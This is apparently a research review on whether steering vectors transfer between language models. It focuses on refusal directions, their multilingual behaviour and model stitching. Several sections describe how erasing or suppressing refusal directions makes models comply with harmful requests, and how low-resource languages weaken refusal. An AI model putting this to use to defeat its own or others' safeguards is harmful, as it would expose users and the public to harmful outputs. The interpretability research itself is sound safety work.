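Another problem with the counts is that they show what a behaviour affects, whereas a transfer depends on what the behaviour needs. Ong and colleagues found that the two can differ sharply. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The same table could be used to measure how much a behaviour changes when researchers steer the others, which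 is closer to what the hypothesis requires. However, a behaviour that changes easily may not depend on much.

The closest match to a list of protein partners would be the features in earlier layers that a behaviour reads. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features on Gemma 2 2B and found that they were specific to a task, as neurons were, but only slightly more consistent than neurons from prompt to prompt. The number of partners would also depend on how finely the analyst divides the network. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of a small Qwen model into groups, and a large programming group split into several specialised ones when the number of groups was raised from 10 to 20.

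None of these measures is good enough to use alone. If several of them ranked a set of behaviours in the same order, that ranking would be a reasonable basis for a test.

### How separable capabilities are

The connectivity of refusal and reasoning should be measured, rather than assumed to be low for refusal and high for reasoning. Recent work on how models divide up their abilities gives reason to doubt the assumption about reasoning.

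Ordinary language-model training does not penalise using more neurons, which is some reason to expect that the models are not very modular. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small simulated networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel "retina". They scored modularity by how many connections fell within clusters, compared with chance. Networks evolved for performance alone scored 0.18. When connections were also penalised, the score rose to 0.42, and 56% of runs handled left and right in separate modules, which never happened without the penalty.

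Large models nevertheless seem to separate some abilities. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they built pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference. They then overwrote the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. For formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and code, the figures were 32.0% and 3.0%, which is evidence against the view that reasoning is spread over the whole network.

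*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports more mixed results from three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It looked for neurons whose activity came mostly from one kind of text. About 1% of neurons were strongly selective for English, Spanish, Chinese or code, and disabling one group made the model worse at that kind of text but had almost no effect on the others. For four groups of academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons passed the same threshold. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the activations more than 85% of the time, so information can evidently be decodable from a model's activations without being separable from the rest of the model.

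The two results don't contradict each other, because a neuron can be active on every subject and still determine the answer in only one. Armstrong and colleagues also found that subjects were partly separate, since disabling a subject's preferred neurons hurt that subject up to 2.4 times as much as it hurt the others. Their clearest evidence of entanglement is that disabling the code neurons cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the English or Chinese neurons also lowered accuracy on these problems, by 13 and 10 points respectively.

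*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) applied a stricter test to Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, and found less modularity. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers chose six groups of 16 experts that the router favoured for a language or a capability, and recorded what they expected each group to do before disabling any of them. To pass, disabling a group had to affect its own domain more than disabling random experts did, and the group's worst side effect had to be at most a third of its main effect.

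Only the Arabic group passed the conservative version of the test. The Spanish group looked separate on one text collection but not on another. The mathematics group looked separate when the team measured the probability of a reference solution. But when the model solved problems itself, disabling that group lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on a general exam, although those tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

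Languages were the most separable abilities in this work, although the Spanish and Chinese groups in Command A+ both failed the conservative test. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) supports this finding. The activation channels most associated with mathematics or science overlapped little between languages and more between subjects within one language. Whether reasoning is separable depends on what it is compared with. It may use different neurons from social judgement but still overlap considerably with code and general problem-solving. A transfer test therefore has to measure how connected its chosen capability is to others.

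### Measuring divergence

In the *E. coli* study, each pair of proteins had its own divergence value. Most of the measures available for language models compare whole models or whole layers, so they give every behaviour the same value.

One candidate measure is the loss after stitching, meaning how much worse the joined model predicts text than the recipient does alone. But a small loss is weak evidence of similarity. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched image classifiers to models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even to clustered random noise. If the inputs fall into clusters, a learned map can apparently move each cluster to where the recipient will classify it correctly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that the problem arises because ordinary stitching can't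 detect which differences between inputs each model ignores.

Stitching loss also depends on direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that a good map from model A to model B doesn't guarantee a good one from B to A, so a pair of models can have two different divergences. Using the same stitch to measure divergence and to transfer the steering vector also risks circularity. A badly fitted stitch will raise the measured divergence and impair the transfer, so the two will correlate regardless of how similar the models are.

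The other common approach is to feed the same texts to both models and check whether texts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, which requires no map. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores this from 0 to 1, and rotating either model's vectors doesn't change the score, so 1 − CKA could serve as a measure of divergence.

CKA can be higher between untrained networks than between trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families and found an average of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score for unrelated models also grows roughly with d/n, where d is the vector width and n is the number of texts, so wide models look similar by default. The paper corrects for this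 by repeatedly shuffling which text goes with which vector and counting only the similarity that exceeds the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the overall similarity between vision and language models disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in both. Neighbour overlap is also easier to interpret, because the chance level for k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 texts.

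Divergence between two models also varies by layer. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict whether the model's answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Two models can thus process a question in similar ways but diverge when producing the answer, so there may be much more divergence in the layers behind a late-acting behaviour than in those behind an early-acting one.

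Similar activations do not guarantee a working transfer. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) fitted maps for four pairs of models. In three pairs, a mapped activation identified the right question from 20 candidates 45 to 50% of the time. The fourth map, into a model whose encoder reads text in both directions, did no better than chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then tested the three successful pairs by inserting the mapped activations while the recipient was generating text. The output moved towards the right question in only one pair, in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when the activations came from a wrong question. The other two pairs had done at least as well as this one at identifying the question. The positive result is tentative because each pair had only 30 trials.

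### The prediction

Suppose these problems are manageable and one can place connectivity C and divergence D on scales from 0 to 1. The hypothesis then concerns the equation

T = a − bC − cD − dCD

where T is transferability. The constant b is the cost of connectivity at any distance, and c is the cost of distance for any behaviour. The constant d is the extra cost when both are high, and the hypothesis predicts that it is positive. This is the equation from the bacterial case with the signs reversed (d is now a constant, and capital D is the divergence).

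Take some invented values, T = 0.9 − 0.1C − 0.1D − 0.5CD, and compare a behaviour with few connections to one with many.

| | D = 0.2 | D = 0.8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| C = 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The first behaviour loses 0.12 and the second loses 0.30 when moved to the more distant recipient. If d were zero, both would lose the same amount, and the hypothesis would be wrong even if the connected behaviour did worse in every recipient.

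The two entries of 0.72 show how comparing results from separate papers can mislead. If one team moves refusal between model families and another moves reasoning within a family, they might get the same score and conclude that connectivity makes no difference. Researchers have to test the same behaviours at the same distances. They also need several behaviours and several distances, because any two behaviours differ in many ways besides connectivity, and so do any two pairs of models.

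If T is measured as recovery, it equals 1 for every behaviour when donor and recipient are the same model, because the transferred component is the native one, so b should drop out. But transfer to any other model usually adds a translation step, which might harm connected behaviours even when the two models are closely related. Testing whether the damage grows with distance therefore requires model pairs at a range of distances.

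Ceiling effects could also produce a positive d by accident. If a refusal vector is stronger than it needs to be, it could lose a third of its force in translation and still make the model refuse every time. Its score would stay flat as the distance grew, just as the hypothesis predicts for a behaviour with few connections. Testing each vector at several strengths would help detect this.

### Where the analogy is weak

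Natural selection determines whether a transferred gene stays in its new host, but steering vectors go through no similar process. An engineer inserts a vector, runs a benchmark and has the result the same day. This is closer to the *E. coli* libraries than to the surveys of natural transfers. The lack of selection is partly an advantage, since researchers can still study failed transfers if they are published.

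The engineer also supplies a translation map, while a foreign protein has to work in the new cell as it is. If two models differ only by a rotation, a good map removes the whole difference, so only the divergence that remains after translation matters. The map also introduces a bias. Researchers usually fit it on ordinary text, so it may be most accurate for patterns that are common there. A behaviour that is rare in that text could then transfer badly even if it has few connections.

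Researchers have not agreed on an interaction network for any language model. Biologists choose different cut-offs for protein interactions, but they can check physically whether two proteins bind. Li and Subramani ran two standard methods for finding the important heads and blocks on the same tasks and models. The two methods' results for one task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods gave more similar results for two different tasks (0.56). The results of a test that used only one method could therefore reflect that method's biases.

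### Elicitation and installation

The comparison between refusal and reasoning has a more specific flaw. Almost every chat model, meaning a model tuned to act as an assistant, already refuses some requests. A refusal vector from another model may therefore only activate behaviour that the recipient already has. This is called elicitation, whereas installation gives the recipient something it lacks. Elicitation is like sending a cell a chemical signal that turns on a gene it already has, rather than transferring a new gene.

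*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from training the full model, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. If such a small change can elicit a capability, a badly translated vector might do so too, and successful transfer would then be weak evidence that the donor model's mechanisms fit the recipient well.

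A benchmark score before training can't distinguish the two cases, since a model may fail a task because it can't do it or because nothing has prompted it to. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure based on how the model learns:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to encode the correct answer to example i just before training on it, and L is the average number the finished model needs for a new example. The difference is the information the model has absorbed.

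For example, suppose two models each start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.5 after one example, so its excess description length is 2.5 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 1.75 bits per answer, so its excess is about 1,250 bits. Their starting and final scores are identical, but the first model probably already had the ability. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance.

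The tasks in *Bits That Count* included multi-step reasoning, so capabilities can be latent too. A paper that "transfers reasoning" into a model that already reasons fairly well may be reporting elicitation just as much as one that transfers refusal. The confound doesn't always favour the narrow behaviour, but it is severe in comparisons between refusal and a capability the recipient lacks.

Biologists had a similar problem separating connectivity from function, and Burch and colleagues handled it by testing translation genes and other genes separately. Tests on models could likewise be split into two groups. The first would cover things the recipient can already do, such as refusing and solving familiar types of mathematics problem. The second would cover things it can't do, such as habitually ending answers with an invented word and reading a language missing from its training data. If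 connected behaviours lose more with distance in both groups, connectivity is a plausible cause. If the gap appears only when refusal is compared with reading the new language, elicitation explains it better. Steering vectors are poorly suited to the second group because adding a direction doesn't create new circuits, so evidence about installing behaviours will have to come mostly from methods that change the recipient's weights.

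## How separable refusal is within one model

Refusal is the standard example of a narrow behaviour, and it should be easy to transfer if its connectivity is low. Refusing involves two separate tasks, judging that a request calls for refusal and producing the refusal. Producing it could be very simple even if the judgement draws on much of what the model knows.

### The single-direction finding

Researchers usually look for a refusal direction by taking a difference in means. They run a chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the same layer and the same point near the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

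r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

If the activations average (4, 1, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) on harmless ones, then r is the difference, (3, 0, 0). Subtracting cancels anything the two sets share, such as being instructions in English, but keeps every average difference between them, whether or not it has to do with refusing.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction for each of 13 chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests when unmodified, and far fewer once the direction was erased from the residual stream. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma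 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

The direction could represent either the harmfulness of a request or the model's refusal, since both distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal may therefore be less like a switch than this result suggested.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concern content: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, two general sets of unsafe requests, and a set designed to expose over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The other four cover requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability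 the model lacks, or treat it as a person.

Each category's direction was computed from 32 requests of that kind and 32 ordinary ones. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes were almost parallel (0.92), while those for one of the general safety sets and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular (0.13). Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, since resampling the prompts within a category gave directions with average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. The ordinary requests for ten of the eleven categories came from the same pool. This gives their directions something in common, so the refusals themselves may differ more than the cosines indicate.

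Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 benign, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. At high strength, almost every direction made the models refuse almost everything. In Gemma, refusal rates rose to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on benign ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

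Weaker steering does reveal some differences between directions, though, which are hard to see when a model refuses everything. At the second-lowest of four strengths in Gemma, refusal of harmful prompts was between 91 and 99% for all eleven directions, but refusal of benign prompts ranged from 38%, for three of the four categories of unanswerable request, to 82% for professional advice. The paper acknowledges that the directions' effects differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical at high strength. Comparisons between directions are also more reliable here than comparisons with the unsteered model, because the lowest strength gave over-refusal of only 20 to 29%, which doesn't fit the 50% stated for the unsteered model. One direction, for incomplete requests in Qwen, failed even at high strength, leaving refusals at about half.

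The directions also changed how the models refused. In Gemma, all 25 responses steered with the direction for unsupported requests cited the model's limitations, while 76% of those steered with the direction for incomplete requests treated the prompt as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama. The team also rewrote a set of safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping their topics, and recomputed the direction. Refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting safety prompts as unclear requests had no such effect, and the reverse shifts, towards safety refusals, were small enough to be due to chance.

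Suppressing a direction had less uniform effects across categories than adding one. When Joad and colleagues suppressed one safety-derived direction in Gemma on 47 previously refused prompts per category, the refusal rate fell to between 0 and 15% in the seven content categories but was still 34 to 45% in the other four. The safety direction is therefore not necessary for every kind of refusal, even though adding almost any refusal direction can cause the model to refuse.

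The paper's other suppression results are harder to interpret. In a mixed pool of 227 prompts that Gemma refused, suppressing any one category's own direction reversed at most 14% of the refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of the safety direction. The paper's summary reports that a direction averaged over all eleven categories reversed 81%, which would be good evidence of a shared core. But in the detailed results, that figure comes from a different selection of prompts, and the eleven-category versions reversed 43 to 46% on average.

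### Many detectors, one control

Different directions could have similar effects if many detectors feed one shared control. Suppose that each category's direction v has length 1 and is the sum of two perpendicular parts:

v = c·s + a part specific to the category

Here s is the control direction, also of length 1, and c is how much of v lies along it. If the category-specific parts are unrelated, the cosine between two such directions is c². With c = 0.7, the cosine is only 0.49, but each direction pushes the control 70% as hard as s would. Both directions therefore have the same effect on a later layer that responds only to s, while the layers that determine the wording can still use the category-specific parts. A direction with c = 0.4 would need 1.75 times the strength to push the control as hard as one with c = 0.7, which might be why the directions for unanswerable requests took effect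 more gradually.

The toy model doesn't explain why the directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal both produced almost total refusal in Gemma at high strength. The cosine between them was −0.06, so at least one of them should barely move a shared control. Later layers are nonlinear and may turn different pushes into the same output. The definition of refusal may also be too broad. Many of the responses produced by the incomplete-request direction expressed confusion, which may not involve the same mechanism as declining a request.

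Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part using sparse autoencoders. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones. They report that about 880 features in each of three layers appear on all eleven lists. That figure must be wrong, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800. The overlap is still large, but a single token normally activates few features, so lists this long may include many that hardly distinguish the prompts. The steering results are better evidence, because small sets of the top-ranked features increased refusal, while random features had much weaker and less consistent effects.

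### A region of refusal directions

Averaging produces one direction per set of prompts, but other directions might work equally well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal while leaving answers to harmless prompts largely unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of these directions, each made up of several perpendicular directions and all their combinations with non-negative weights. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

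This is compatible with Wang, Miehling and colleagues' finding that refusal of harmful requests has a steering dimensionality of one. The dimension of a cone shows how many different directions can each steer refusal, not how many are needed.

Two directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers, because the computation in between mixes them. They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if suppressing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

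Several refusal directions passed this test, each generally weaker than the last but more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing several at once had a greater effect than suppressing one, which suggests that refusal has some redundancy. The researchers note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, so they may have missed other mechanisms. An optimised direction might also control refusal without playing any part in the model's normal behaviour. However, they found inputs that changed one of the independent directions, so ordinary text can affect at least that one.

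The same paper has some evidence on how entangled refusal is with other behaviour. Suppressing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 points in seven models. Suppressing the optimised direction lowered them by 2 to 4 points. Much of the apparent side effect thus came from the imprecision of the difference-in-means direction rather than from suppressing refusal itself.

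### Judging harm and producing a refusal

Some measurements by Joad and colleagues suggest that the standard refusal direction reflects much more than refusal. From a pool of about 20,000 prompts, they made the standard contrast between harmful requests that a model had refused and benign requests that it had answered. They also compared refused benign requests with answered benign requests, where harmfulness should play little part. The cosine between the two resulting directions was only about 0.10, whereas it would be close to 1 if both contrasts isolated refusal. If the refusal labels record Gemma's own responses, most of the standard direction reflects either the harmfulness of the requests or something peculiar to refusing harmful ones.

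Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. In steering experiments, adding the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the instruction. They also found that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

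Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division among individual features. Features common to many kinds of harmful request had a stronger causal effect on refusal, while features specific to one kind mostly encoded the harmful content.

Recognising harm and refusing may also happen at different depths. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model and found that harmful and harmless prompts differed most clearly at layer 9, though the difference was still modest. The change that accompanied refusal was much larger at layer 18 than at layer 11, and its cosine with the harm direction did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. The low cosine alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can affect each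 other. The difference in depth strengthens the case somewhat.

Developers may be able to change how closely harmfulness and refusal are linked within a model. *HARC* (2026) again finds separable directions for the two, and proposes a fine-tuning method that couples them as a defence.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied which parts of a model's judgement affect its refusals, using four models. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, three directions that represent moral content formed during pretraining, before the model learned to act as an assistant. The refusal direction formed mostly in later training. Its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, about twice the value for a matched random comparison.

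The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied increasingly large parts of the moral representation from one request's activations into the other's, and measured how much the model's decisions changed. The effect on moral judgement kept growing as more of the representation was copied, while the effect on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction. About three quarters of what caused refusal lay outside the moral representation. Suppressing the refusal direction also barely changed moral judgement (0.75 before, 0.73 after).

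This is good evidence that refusal is separable from moral judgement in OLMo-3. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal depended on broad moral content. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were unclear at this sample size. In GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning could either produce or prevent a refusal.

Even in OLMo-3, the judgement behind the single harm signal at the point of refusal may be complex. Earlier layers compute that signal from the text, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the network this takes.

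### Refusal across human languages

If refusal has a shared control but judging whether a request is harmful depends on understanding it, the control should work in many languages while the judgement fails in those the model knows poorly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each language. Directions computed from the English prompts controlled refusal in the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts also worked across languages in all three models where they were tried. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages.

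Yoruba was the exception. Gemma complied with 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba without steering, and still complied with 28% when the researchers added the English direction.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more languages for which little training text exists, using Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language of the request | Compliance with harmful requests | After adding the English direction |
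|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

In English, the model complied with 5% of requests. The English refusal direction still reduced compliance by almost 50 percentage points in Bashkir and Tajik, so part of the control over refusal works even in languages where the model seldom refuses on its own.

Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. An effect in Bashkir or Tajik would be hard to measure, because when a model already complies with 88% of requests, suppressing refusal can add at most 12 points. In English, where there is far more room for an increase, suppressing the Belarusian direction raised compliance to 93%, but suppressing the Bashkir one left it at 6%. The Bashkir direction probably fails because researchers compute each direction from the difference between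 the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, the two sets of prompts differ in content but hardly at all in refusal, so subtracting the averages can't recover a refusal direction.

Researchers disagree about why models fail to refuse in such languages. Wang and colleagues think the models are worse at recognising harmful requests, because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in the activations outside English. Ivanova found the same pattern, with separation scores of 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian and 0.046 in Bashkir. But Wang and colleagues' own figures for Llama 3.1 8B don't fit this explanation well. The model's separation score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

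*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the models represent harmfulness but don't act on it. An intermediate possibility is that they detect harm too weakly to trigger refusal. In the model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* studied, the harm direction was about 1.5 times as long in English as in any of the Indic languages tested. The cause may well differ between languages and models, but each of these explanations treats recognising harm and acting on it as separate steps.

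### A question that is harmful only in context

Some requests are harmful only because of their context. Joad and colleagues give a pair of prompts that comes close to such a case. When asked how to erase evidence from a crime scene, the model refuses on safety grounds. When asked how to get rid of "the stuff at the place" before "they" come, it asks for clarification. On its own, the vague question could come from someone tidying up before guests arrive, but if the user has just described committing an assault, it means much the same as the explicit one.

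To tell these situations apart, a model has to work out that "they" are the police and "the stuff" is evidence, and understand why the user wants it gone. This takes general knowledge and an ability to follow a conversation, which the model would also need for tasks unrelated to refusal, such as summarising a crime novel. After recognising the danger, though, it could use the same mechanism it uses for any other refusal.

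Adding a refusal direction doesn't supply this understanding. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it pushes the model towards refusing both the person expecting guests and the one expecting the police. At moderate strength the model might still refuse only the second person, but that would be because its own processing of the request had already brought it closer to refusing. A direction taken from another model would also depend on the recipient model's ability to distinguish the two requests.

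The two prompts are only an illustration, and they differ in wording as well as in how explicit the harm is. A proper test would keep the question identical, vary the preceding conversation, and measure which parts of the network affect the harm signal and which affect the refusal. If controlling refusal is simpler than judging harm, many parts of the network should weaken the harm signal when disabled, but only a few should affect whether that signal leads to refusal.

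## Joining two models with a learned map

Using a refusal direction in another model requires a translation, which model stitching can supply. Stitching also tests how well two models' representations fit together, because the joined model works only if its second half can use what the first half produced. To stitch model A to model B, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run text through the first layers of A and record each token's vector in the residual stream.
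2. Apply a map that turns each vector into one of B's width.
3. Feed the results into a later layer of B and run the rest of B.
4. Measure how well the joined model predicts the next token.

Both models keep their original weights, and training adjusts only the map. The usual measure in the last step is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 means a typical probability of about 5%, and each additional 0.1 lowers that probability by about a tenth of its value.

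Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 to find out whether image classifiers learn equivalent representations. They joined the lower layers of one convolutional neural network (CNN) to the upper layers of another and called the result a "Franken-CNN", according to *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined networks that differed in their random starting weights, width, amount of training or training objective. They took successful joins as evidence that good networks learn roughly the same internal representations, but later researchers have disputed this.

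### Two maps trained together

Chen and colleagues applied the method to pairs of language models of different sizes. For each pair they trained two affine maps at once, one from the smaller model up to the larger and one back down. If x is the smaller model's vector for a token and y is the larger model's vector for the same token, the maps are

up(x) = xM + m

down(y) = yN + n

where M and N are matrices and m and n are constant vectors. Training minimises

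‖up(x) − y‖² + ‖down(y) − x‖² + α‖down(up(x)) − x‖² + α‖up(down(y)) − y‖²

with each squared distance averaged over the dimensions of the vector. The first two terms penalise bad translations. The other two form an inversion penalty, which is large when a vector goes to the other model's space and back and doesn't return to where it started. The larger model's vectors can't return perfectly, since they have to pass through a narrower space. The penalty still made the translations more faithful, and Chen and colleagues settled on α = 1.

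The maps were fitted on 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. For each pair of models, a layer of the smaller model was fixed and matched with the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with its own. For example, layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B was paired with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B.

### Why the weaker model limits the result

The table gives the loss of each model alone and of the joined models. The last column gives the loss when the larger model's own vectors are mapped into the smaller model's space and back before the larger model finishes its computation.

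| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller | Larger, down and up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits how well the combined model performs. This is clearest in GPT-2, where joining the small model's first layers to the medium model's last layers gives a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's own 3.07 and well above the medium model's 2.77. An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift a vector, but it can't add information that the small model's first layers never computed. In the other direction, the larger model's first layers may compute more, but the smaller model's last layers have to be able to use it.

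The last column helps show that width is not the main problem. In Gemma, mapping the 9B model's vectors down to the 2B model's width and back up adds 0.30 to its loss, while starting from the 2B model's real activations adds 0.92. Both versions pass through the 2B model's width and use the same upward map and final layers, so most of the damage must come from what the 2B model's first layers failed to compute, or computed in a form that the map can't convert.

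All six joined models did worse than the weaker of their two source models, by 0.01 to 0.76, so the weaker model isn't the only limit on performance. Translation errors presumably account for some of the gap.

### What the maps carried across

A low loss shows that the joined model can still predict ordinary text, but a particular component might fail to transfer. Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of component.

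Sparse autoencoders transferred poorly. Because the maps are affine, folding them into the smaller model's autoencoder gives a new autoencoder that reads the larger model directly. In Gemma, the new autoencoder left 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained, while the original left 21% unexplained in the smaller model. For GPT-2 the figures were 39% and 11%. This is partly because the new autoencoder can only detect and write features within a subspace that has no more dimensions than the smaller model's activations.

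The transferred autoencoder was more useful as a starting point for training. For the larger Pythia model, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than training from random values. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as much computation as a full autoencoder run. The saving depends on already having a trained autoencoder for the smaller model.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, mostly transferred. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Pythia model for eight yes-or-no tasks, then applied them to the larger model's activations after mapping those into the smaller model's activation space. Probes that used the whole activation vector did about as well as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used up to 50 autoencoder features beat random features on most tasks but did badly on the code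 and language tasks. Retraining the probes on the same features fixed this, so the mapped activations evidently still contained the features, and only how the probe combined them needed adjusting.

The steering tests are closer to moving a behaviour. Chen and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from English to 20 other European languages, and used them to steer the two Gemma models on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. Without steering, at most 1% of responses were in the target language. These are some of the results with steering:

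| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

Recovery for German is about 0.98 in both directions, while for Czech it is close to zero. The 9B model's own vectors failed, scoring 9% or less, for nine languages that are consecutive in the alphabetical list of language codes, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro). This pattern suggests a fault in the experiment more than a fact about those languages. The ratio of transferred to native performance therefore means little for these nine, including French, where the transferred vector did far better than the 9B model's own.

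Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText. The maps were trained on very little Latvian or Czech, so they may have been inaccurate for those languages, or the models might represent rarer languages less similarly. Either explanation is a problem for a simple test of connectivity. Answering in German and answering in Czech are the same kind of behaviour and probably have similar connections to the rest of the model, yet German transferred almost perfectly and Czech hardly at all.

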